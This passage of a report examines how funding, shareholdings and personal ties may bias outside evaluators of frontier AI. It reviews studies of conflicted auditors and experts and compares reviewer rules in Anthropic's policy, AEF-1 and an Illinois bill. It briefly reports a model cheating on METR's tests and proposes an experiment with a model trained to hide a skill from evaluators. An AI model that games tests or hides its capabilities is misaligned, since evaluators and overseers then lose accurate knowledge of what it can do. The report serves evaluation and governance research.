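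This kind of funding can disappear, as it did when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed a charitable fund that promised grants for AI safety. After the collapse, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. According to Fortune (2025), the Anthropic stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers. Recipients of money from Anthropic's staff would be less likely to have to return it, because the staff earned their shares legitimately, but those shares could lose value just as fast.

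Evaluators could soon have access to a great deal of philanthropic money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at about $38 billion in early 2026, based on an estimate that each founder owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. At November's valuation of about $1.1 trillion, the same calculation gives about $110 billion, before accounting for any reduction in the founders' stakes as Anthropic issued new stock. The founders have not named recipients and could change their minds.

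Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might serve as the company's external reviewers. The policy requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that owns no shares but expects donations from people who do would technically comply, even though its budget would depend on Anthropic's success.

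Donations to AVERI show that developers' staff already fund work on outside scrutiny, though the money may have come from salaries rather than shares. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free model access from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rule against cash matters more now because AVERI, which had planned to leave audits to others, tested one of Google's smaller models in the summer of 2026. The test was a pilot of a method that hid the questions from Google and the model's workings from AVERI. AVERI took no payment. Google received a confidential report, and no score was published.

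METR has a stricter rule. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it refused gifts from AI companies' executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and was usually stricter in practice. It now refuses gifts from any frontier developer's staff. This removes the most direct way for money from a developer's shares to fund METR's salaries, and probably costs METR a lot in donations.

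But METR's stated rule doesn't mention investors or former employees, who may have kept their shares. METR would have to turn down $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic, yet it can accept a grant recommended by a fund that Anthropic's first lead investor finances. A limit based on how much of an AI company a donor owns would make more sense than one based on where the donor works, though METR could keep the present rule as well.

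Evaluators' fear of upsetting a donor would be a greater danger than their concern for the share price. Suppose a group of Anthropic staff sets aside $100 million in shares for charity and plans to give 5% of it to one evaluator. A harsh report that cut the share price by 1% would cost the evaluator $50,000, while one that annoyed the donors enough to cancel the gift would cost it $5 million.

TNW takes the point about share prices further and argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If prices crashed, the budget for auditing would shrink just as the case for it grew. The claim seems exaggerated for now, since most of what Coefficient has given so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. It would be fair if the field came to rely on gifts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff.

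### The critics' case

Critics of this funding agree that it comes from too few people, but they disagree about which way it tilts the results.

One group thinks it produces alarm. On this view, donors who expect a catastrophe pay researchers who expect one too. These researchers build tests for catastrophic abilities, and their results then support laws that the donors already wanted. People from quite different fields have made parts of this argument:

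- The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru wrote in Wired in 2022 that rich backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, were steering AI research towards hypothetical future systems and away from harms that people already suffer.
- In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to the standards agency NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that work in the field was often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from other experts, and they asked how NIST would choose recipients.
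- The venture capitalist David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear in order to capture its regulators.

Gebru's complaint is about priorities, and the committee's is about scientific quality. Sacks's is about commercial advantage, and it is the only one of the three that depends on someone having a financial motive.

There is reasonable evidence that donors set priorities. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for capability evaluations and expected to give $0.2 million to $5 million to each. New benchmarks had to bear on global catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in (not just rule out) serious risks". A benchmark of whether chatbots give poor people worse advice would not have qualified. But Open Philanthropy did not ask for frightening results, and it also wanted a low score to correspond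 to poor performance in the real world, as a sceptic would.

Other critics think the money makes evaluators too lenient with developers, particularly Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If so, groups that help a company look responsible will outgrow groups that want it to stop. Coefficient rejected Elmore's application and provides most of Transformer's funding, so neither source is disinterested.

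Both groups point to the overlap in careers and friendships. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators in the Hugging Face case, had worked for years at Open Philanthropy. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

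The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety start-up that closed after Coefficient declined to give it $1 million, said the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". *Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses this to argue that organisations can drift towards a funder's views without anyone telling them to. The essay is careless in places. For example, it puts Coefficient's giving across all causes since 2011 at about $336 million, when the true figure is around $7 billion. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would leave no evidence for an investigator to find.

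Both charges could be true of the same evaluator, which might exaggerate how dangerous AI is in general and also be too lenient toward the company that takes the danger most seriously. That combination would suit Anthropic, which tells the public that AI is dangerous and that careful companies should be the ones to build it. A test for bias therefore has to cover both the evaluator's absolute ratings and how its ratings of different developers compare.

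### How funders and evaluators reply

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might matter, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team may then tell other approvers about any conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or have the staff member stand aside. Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

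These rules are sensible, and they are stricter about friendships than most of the evaluators' own rules. They apply to people who work at Coefficient. The public summary doesn't mention shares that Moskovitz, Tuna or other donors own, which is the conflict the critics care about most.

Disclosure is better than critics sometimes acknowledge. Epoch publishes its grants with dates, so anyone can add them up, and lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic on the same page. Other organisations disclose less. In March 2026, Transformer found no published policy at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI on donations from frontier companies' staff.

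Epoch says that when it chooses partners, it asks whether it will have full independence over anything it publishes. A promise of independence protects the text of a report, but researchers may still not propose work that they expect the likely funder to find uninteresting.

Having more donors protects an evaluator better, because one with ten equal donors can afford to lose one. Coefficient encourages this and has occasionally matched other people's gifts dollar for dollar. It has also conceded that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and has invited others to correct its blind spots. But ten donors who take advice from the same few people don't add much variety of opinion. Pew's money therefore does more to broaden the range of views among METR's funders than an equal sum from another AI safety fund would.

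The strongest reply is that nobody else was paying. Berger told Semafor that organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith, 2026). Tech Policy Press, which published a proposal for developers to pool money for assessments, agrees that philanthropy has helped fill the gap but calls it unpredictable and insufficient.

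Without Redwood and METR, OpenAI would have had trouble finding anyone outside the industry to investigate the July break-in so quickly. That is a good defence of the donors' record, but a weaker argument for continuing in the same way now that Illinois is about to require audits and several governments have their own institutes.

### Results that went against expectations

METR's best-known result of 2025 is evidence that donors' beliefs do not determine evaluators' findings. For the study, METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's models of early 2025.

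The programmers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR lists the trial among the work its donors made possible.

In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up in which tasks took about 18% less time with AI among programmers returning from the first trial and about 4% less among new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR warned that the figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted to use it. It concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, and began redesigning the experiment.

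Many people in METR's circle expect AI to automate its own research soon, and the first result was awkward for that view. METR published it anyway, with enough detail about the method for critics to attack it. When later evidence pointed the other way, METR published that too, along with the reasons to distrust it. This is good evidence that METR reports what it finds once it has run a study.

METR's slowdown finding is not much evidence about the rest of the charge. It concerned ordinary programming with the tools of the day, so it didn't challenge any donor's view of what models would do in five years. It also did METR no harm, and probably raised its standing among sceptics. In the same year, METR reported that the length of task AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months, a finding its supporters were happy to quote. One example, chosen because it goes against the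 charge, can't show how often results fit the charge or which studies METR never considered.

Evidence on actual capability ratings would be more useful, and there is a little. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical for self-improvement, although its measurements varied so widely that an organisation wanting to raise alarm could have avoided that conclusion. Epoch published a FrontierMath score for the public o3 that was far lower than the one OpenAI had announced.

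SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, is harder to judge. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and notes that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's grade three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, but still ranks Anthropic first. The low grade is evidence against simple favouritism. An investor would care most about the ranking, though, and the ranking might also be correct.

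A proper test would compare how evaluators with different funding rate the same models, given similar access and token budgets. If evaluators funded by AI safety donations regularly rated the models as more dangerous than commercial security firms and government institutes did, the critics would have a strong case. That case would be weaker if later events showed that the donor-funded evaluators had been right.

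### A shared belief and a financial stake

Much of the argument about philanthropic funding of evaluators confuses a financial stake with a belief about AI risk. Someone who expects a catastrophe doesn't get richer by being right, and might be relieved to be wrong. The two also need different remedies. Shareholders can remove their financial stake by selling their shares, but people can't discard a belief that way, and it would be unreasonable to exclude everyone who has formed an opinion about AI risk after studying it for years.

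A belief can still do harm, particularly when every outside evaluator shares it. A tester who expects to find a dangerous ability will search hard for it, but may be less likely to check whether an impressive result came from a leaked answer or a lenient grader. A field of such testers would be better at catching developers who understate a capability than those who overstate one. The field needs some qualified sceptics, but current donors have less reason to look for them.

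Funders' reputations are also at stake. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety had "aged really well and look quite prescient". His assessment seems fair, but a foundation that has spent a decade acting on a prediction would find it embarrassing to fund evidence against it.

An evaluator's beliefs about AI can also lead it to take a financial stake. Epoch says its staff are split on whether AI progress is good, and it takes no position. But it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a clever hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in what investors conclude about AI progress, and Epoch's benchmarks help them judge that progress. Epoch could remove the conflict by selling the stocks, without its researchers having to change their views on AI.

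## What studies show about conflicts and expert judgement

Shares, free tokens and the hope of another contract all give a reviewer a reason to prefer one finding. The best evidence on whether such reasons change findings comes from outside AI. Researchers have run experiments on pollution auditors and courtroom experts, and have compared the votes of drug advisers with and without company ties.

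### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. The safeguards are fairly strict on paper. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

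Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and they randomly picked about half of them for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (roughly $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
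- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

At the other plants, many of the reports were false. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, but few of the repeat readings did. These plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so presumably many auditors did not take them all.

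Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once (15 did in the second year), and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

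Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but they did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can simply keep the money, and one who faces checks but depends on clients for work still gains from a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

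An AI evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has the same incentive to seem lenient as Gujarat's auditors had, and Gujarat's experience suggests that certification and limits on repeat business don't remove it. The size of the effect is much less likely to apply to AI evaluators, because Gujarat's auditors could invent numbers that hardly anyone read. METR and Apollo Research publish their methods and would lose a great deal if caught making up a result, so a conflicted AI evaluator is more likely to stop testing early than to lie.

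Repeat tests would also be harder to interpret. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but a second team that gets a higher score from a model may just have used more tokens or a better scaffold. The second team would have to rerun the original set-up exactly to check the reported score, then try a stronger set-up to check whether the first team had done enough to bring out the model's capabilities.

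The fall in pollution depended on a regulator with the power to penalize plants, which had cut off utilities to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. A developer that decides for itself what to do about a bad evaluation has much less reason to respond.

### Experts who know which side hired them

In Gujarat many auditors must have known that their figures were wrong. An expert who is trying to be honest can also drift towards the client's position, as Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) found in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*

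The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an experiment in which researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency that supposedly had a large batch of cases to review. Weeks later they returned, met a real lawyer and scored offenders' risk on two standard instruments. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all 108 had the same four files.

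Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had, with effect sizes of up to d = 0.85. The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Some experts showed no bias.

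Random assignment matters here because lawyers look for sympathetic experts. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that opposing experts in real cases had disagreed along party lines, but it was unclear whether lawyers had picked them for their views or being hired had changed their views. The experiment showed that being hired can change experts' views on its own. In follow-up surveys, the experts knew this bias existed but often didn't see that they were prone to it. The Anthropic employee who never noticed thinking about equity while arguing for costly safety measures could have had the same blind spot.

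Experts also choose which side they are willing to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Most would take a capital case from either side or from the court. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would work only for the prosecution. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would work for anyone. People who volunteer to contest a developer's claims will probably differ from other qualified people in a similar way, even before anyone hires them.

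Later experiments have had less clear results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge a child's allegation of abuse. Each was told, at random, that they were working for the defence, the prosecution side or the court. The three groups' final ratings didn't differ significantly, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than those on the prosecution side. Teaching half of the participants a structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert cite earlier experiments in which asking people to consider both sides didn't help either, and one in which the bias didn't appear.

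The weaker results may reflect weaker pressure. Otzipka and Volbert's participants worked online for a voucher worth a few euros, and more than half were students. Murrie and colleagues' experts were established professionals who thought they were working for a real client. Their situation was closer to that of an expert hired by a developer, but it would be wrong to treat 0.85 as the typical effect size.

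This research applies to any expert hired by one side, including counter-experts as well as a company's own experts. A specialist paid by a campaign group to challenge a rating will probably come to see the model as more dangerous, and may sincerely believe that only the evidence persuaded them. An adjudicator should expect experts on both sides to favour the side that hired them, and shouldn't assume that the truth is halfway between them. Murrie and colleagues compared only prosecution with defence, so their result doesn't show which side's scores were more accurate.

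The allegiance effect seems to be stronger when experts have more discretion. According to Otzipka and Volbert, Murrie and colleagues found a stronger effect on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which relies on the clinician's judgement, than on a more standardised instrument. *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, Palo Alto University's summary of a 2016 experiment in which 100 specialists reviewed a police interview of a child, suggests that the quality of the evidence matters too. An AI evaluator has little discretion when counting the exploits a model completed, but a lot when deciding whether they amount to a "Critical" capability or how to count attempts in which the model cheated, as METR had to do with Sol.

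The forensic experts also received a complete file, whereas an AI tester has to find the evidence. These experiments therefore can't show whether people search less thoroughly when their client would prefer that they find nothing, which may be the bigger problem for AI.

### Drug advisers with company ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside scientists to vote on a drug before deciding whether to approve it. These advisers are the closest parallel to adjudicators, and many have financial ties to drug companies.

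In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant declared a conflict, but only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal. For 76 meetings with a clear vote on a specific drug, they recalculated the result without the conflicted voters. Removing everyone with any conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but it would not have reversed the outcome at any of them.

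Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, so this finding was awkward for the group to publish. Part of the explanation is that 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous, and removing a few members can change the result only when a vote is close. But at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which the study didn't cover, advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

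Conflicts had a small association with how individual members voted. Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Those with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely to do so, which is odd because a competitor would presumably prefer the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the drug's own maker, too few to tell whether those ties were associated with votes. They suggest that a tie to any company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

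*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers over 15 years. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that advisers with ties voted for the sponsor (the company that makes the drug) with the odds for advisers without ties. The last column converts these ratios into probabilities, assuming that an adviser without ties has a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor.

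| Adviser's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties are associated with bias towards the sponsor and that ties to several companies are not. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two groups differ. The ties also weren't assigned at random. A company is likely to invite scientists who already think well of its products onto its advisory board, so some of the fivefold difference in odds probably existed before the company paid them.

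A literature review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed but found a much more consistent pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. Some of these speakers represent patients' groups that drug companies fund. Their conflict is less direct, similar to that of an AI evaluator whose donors own shares in a developer.

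The drug studies support being more suspicious of an AI evaluator that works for one developer than of one that works for several. But an evaluator with several clients still depends on the industry to keep hiring evaluators, and Lurie and colleagues' result for competitors is a reason to worry about that dependence. Such an evaluator might compare its clients fairly and still be too generous to all of them.

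The finding that conflicts rarely changed the outcome of FDA committee votes is less reassuring for small AI panels. FDA committees had a median of nine members, plus four voting consultants, and companies had to submit clinical trial evidence. A panel of three people judging an ambiguous threshold would have more close votes, and one conflicted member could decide them.

### Could the FDA have found other experts?

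The FDA granted waivers to advisers with conflicts of interest on the grounds that it needed their knowledge, and it paid a consulting firm to examine this argument. The resulting study, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), scored the expertise of 124 committee members at 16 meetings on an index of years of experience, number of publications and citation record. Members with waivers averaged 0.40, and members without them averaged 0.31.

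Ackerley and colleagues then looked for people who could replace 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 candidates whose index was at least as high as the average for members with waivers, but disclosures in the candidates' papers suggested that many would need waivers too. The researchers didn't contact any candidates to ask about their interests or availability. They called the possibility of a conflict-free panel "speculative" and expected the search to be slow and expensive.

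Consumer groups disagreed. FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported that several of them had reanalysed the data and told the FDA's commissioner that the agency could easily find qualified people without conflicts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took a middle position. Its *FDA Advisory Committees* reported that FDA staff and former advisers generally agreed that the agency and the industry wanted the same leading experts. But the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth to find candidates, and the GAO thought wider outreach might have helped. Lurie and colleagues had also found that seven of the 16 committees in their study had conflict rates of 20% or less.

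The gap between 0.40 and 0.31 is weak support for the waivers. The index measures eminence, and companies like to hire eminent people, so one would expect a gap even if conflicted members were no better at judging a drug. Ackerley and colleagues' more useful finding is that the dollar value of a member's conflict had almost no relationship to the member's expertise. The FDA could therefore have excluded the people with the largest stakes without lowering the average level of expertise, though it might still have lost a specialist it needed for a particular drug.

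Much as in medicine, AI developers and anyone who wants to review them compete for the same people. Medicine's method of searching for unconflicted experts would be harder to use in AI, because publications are a poor guide to whether someone can get the most out of a new model, and disclosures in AI papers would probably miss most people's shareholdings. Medicine also has many more specialists who have never worked for the company under review. In both fields, though, it seems nobody can know whether unconflicted reviewers exist until someone has advertised widely and asked them.

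### What AI evaluation reports disclose

Research on conflicts in AI evaluation is at an earlier stage, partly because many evaluation reports have left out the information it needs. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside organisations. It scored each report's disclosure of nine kinds of information as 0 (nothing), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive), and did not score the quality of the testing.

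The reports did fairly well on the scope of the evaluation, with an average of 1.25, and on its limitations, with 1.30, but much worse on the evaluators' access and resources, with 0.35. The lowest average was 0.15, for how the evaluators had been selected and paid. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about that, all from developers. The seven from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero on this item. Twelve reports mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations.

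These scores rest on the reviewers' own reading, and some are out of date. METR's 2026 reports, for instance, disclose much more about its ties to developers. An organisation that leaves its funding out of a report also isn't concealing it if it explains it elsewhere, as METR does on its website. But anyone testing whether paid evaluators had reached milder conclusions in those 20 reports would have had to collect most of the data from other sources.

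Comparisons between a developer's result and an outsider's are also hard to interpret, because the two may have tested different versions of a model. OpenAI's and Epoch's FrontierMath scores for o3, for example, came from different versions, so they could have differed even if neither organisation had any stake in the result. The study that mapped evaluators' funders didn't test whether funding affected their results. None of this evidence isolates the effect of funding on an AI evaluation.

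### An experiment for AI

A good experiment would give every evaluator the same model, token budget and fee, and vary only what the evaluator stands to gain. The researchers would also need to know the model's true ability, without the evaluators knowing it, so that they could check the reports against it. They could arrange this by training an openly available model to hide a harmless skill, such as solving a certain kind of programming puzzle, unless the evaluator uses a particular style of prompt or does some fine-tuning.

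Each team would get a week to test the model, along with its developer's claim that the model lacked the skill. All teams would earn the same flat fee. The researchers would tell a random half of the teams that the developer would choose which teams to hire for a second, better-paid job, and tell the other half that a lottery would decide. They would have to keep both promises. Separately, they would warn a random half of all the teams that someone might repeat their tests. This would separate the effects of two of the changes that Duflo and colleagues had to introduce together.

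The main outcome would be whether a team reported the hidden skill. The researchers should also record how much of its token budget each team used and how many scaffolds it tried, to show whether dependent teams had searched less or had found the skill and played it down.

Suppose 60% of the teams in the lottery group found the skill and only 40% of those hoping to please the developer did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need this many teams in each group:

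(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

That makes about 190 teams. If each team had two people working for five days at $1,500 a day each, wages would come to roughly $2.9 million, about an eighth of Coefficient's October grant to Epoch. Recruiting 380 people would be harder than raising the money, and most would have to be security engineers and graduate students rather than professional evaluators. Fewer teams would be needed if each tested several models or if the study looked only for a larger effect.

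A cheaper experiment could test judgement alone, as Murrie and colleagues did in their forensic experiment. Experts would read an identical file of scores, transcripts and budget curves and estimate the probability that the model met a stated threshold. One group would work for the developer, one for a critic and one for a neutral panel, whose estimates would show whether one side was further from the neutral view than the other. Detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) between any two groups would take about 63 people in each. The developer and the critic should actually hire the experts, with a lottery deciding who works for whom. Deceiving the experts, as the forensic experiment did, would be a mistake in a field this small, because word would spread and evaluators would start to doubt genuine offers.

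Neither experiment would measure the influence of years of friendship with a developer's staff, or of a donor. Two donors with opposing views about AI risk could test their own influence by agreeing on a list of evaluators both would fund, then drawing lots to decide which donor funds each one.

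## Rules for choosing and paying reviewers

Until someone runs these experiments, anyone who writes rules for AI reviewers has to guess which conflicts do the most damage. Four sets of rules make quite different guesses, partly because they cover different jobs:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, covers outside experts who comment on the company's risk reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months to describe the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them.
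- AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers outside organisations that test models.
- Brundage and colleagues propose rules for the auditors they want to see inside frontier developers.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, covers the annual audits that large developers must commission from January 2028.

The Illinois audits have the least to do with disputes about capabilities. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework. An auditor might find that a developer skipped a promised test, but has no duty to judge whether a model can build a working exploit.

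### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic aims to get public outside reviews of its risk reports, but it guarantees a review in only two situations. It must get one, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. It must also get one if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

A report is significantly redacted if people who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, can each decide whether a report meets this definition. Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable, and the bar is very high. Either its models must be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed,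 plausibly because of automated research. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if the company thinks progress would be far slower without AI tools.

Dangerous skills in other fields don't trigger a mandatory review either, even if a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon and Anthropic redacted most of the report on it. A dispute about cyberattack skills, like the one over GPT-5.6, would bring in a reviewer only if Anthropic volunteered or the Trust asked.

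It is unclear whether Anthropic has had to hold a mandatory review since July. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". METR reviewed two sections of a risk report in October and November, but Anthropic may have arranged that voluntarily. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no mandatory review took place, because the Trust can ask for a private review.

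Anthropic's terms for a full review are good. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they think the public redactions are reasonable. They can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

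The timing is worse, because reviewers normally get the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Reviewers can embarrass Anthropic but can't delay its decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier and may require this later.

### Shares

Anthropic has the strictest rule on shares. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individual reviewers, nor anyone above them in the reporting chain may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Including managers is useful because they can soften a report without having worked on it. The rule doesn't mention an organisation's donors, or shares in rival developers.

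Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from owning direct equity in the company they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclosed them. Many frontier AI experts have equity, and the paper warns that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

An audit firm could evade this rule by appointing a lead who owns no shares while a conflicted subcontractor does the real work. Brundage and colleagues accept this, but reply that firms could do the same under any conflict rules. They suggest requiring the lead to sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

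Signing the report makes the lead accountable for what it contains, but does much less to prevent a specialist from leaving something out. If the only person who knows how to get the most out of a model owns $4 million of the developer's shares, the lead may not notice that they stopped testing early. It would be safer to give conflicted specialists work that others can check, such as reading the grader's code or suggesting scaffolds, and let someone without shares decide when to stop testing.

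Illinois forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Such a rule would have stopped Meta from hiring Scale AI after buying 49% of it. But the ban applies to the "third party" that the developer retains, which will usually be a firm. The audit report only has to list its staff's conflicts, so a firm that owns no shares in the developer could apparently send an auditor who does. The Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest".

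AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, says it discloses its funding and potential conflicts and never accepts money that depends on its results. It also doesn't let any developer control its research, organisationally or financially. Evaluators can add stricter rules, as Apollo Research does by recusing staff with a financial interest.

### Friends, former employers and job offers

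Only Anthropic's policy explicitly excludes people because of personal relationships. It lists family relationships, romantic relationships and shared living arrangements, but not friendships, so a close friend of an Anthropic engineer could still be a reviewer.

A narrow definition is easier to enforce, and a ban on friends would probably exclude a large part of the AI safety community in San Francisco. But Anthropic could at least require reviewers to disclose close friendships, as Coefficient Giving does for staff who investigate grants.

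The policy also has no rule about former employees who have sold their shares, or about reviewers negotiating for a job at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. They don't say how long these should be, and they admit that a long one might exclude too many people. In that case, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a specific technical task.

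*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds rotation, which replaces evaluators periodically so that they don't become too familiar with the company or come to share its outlook.

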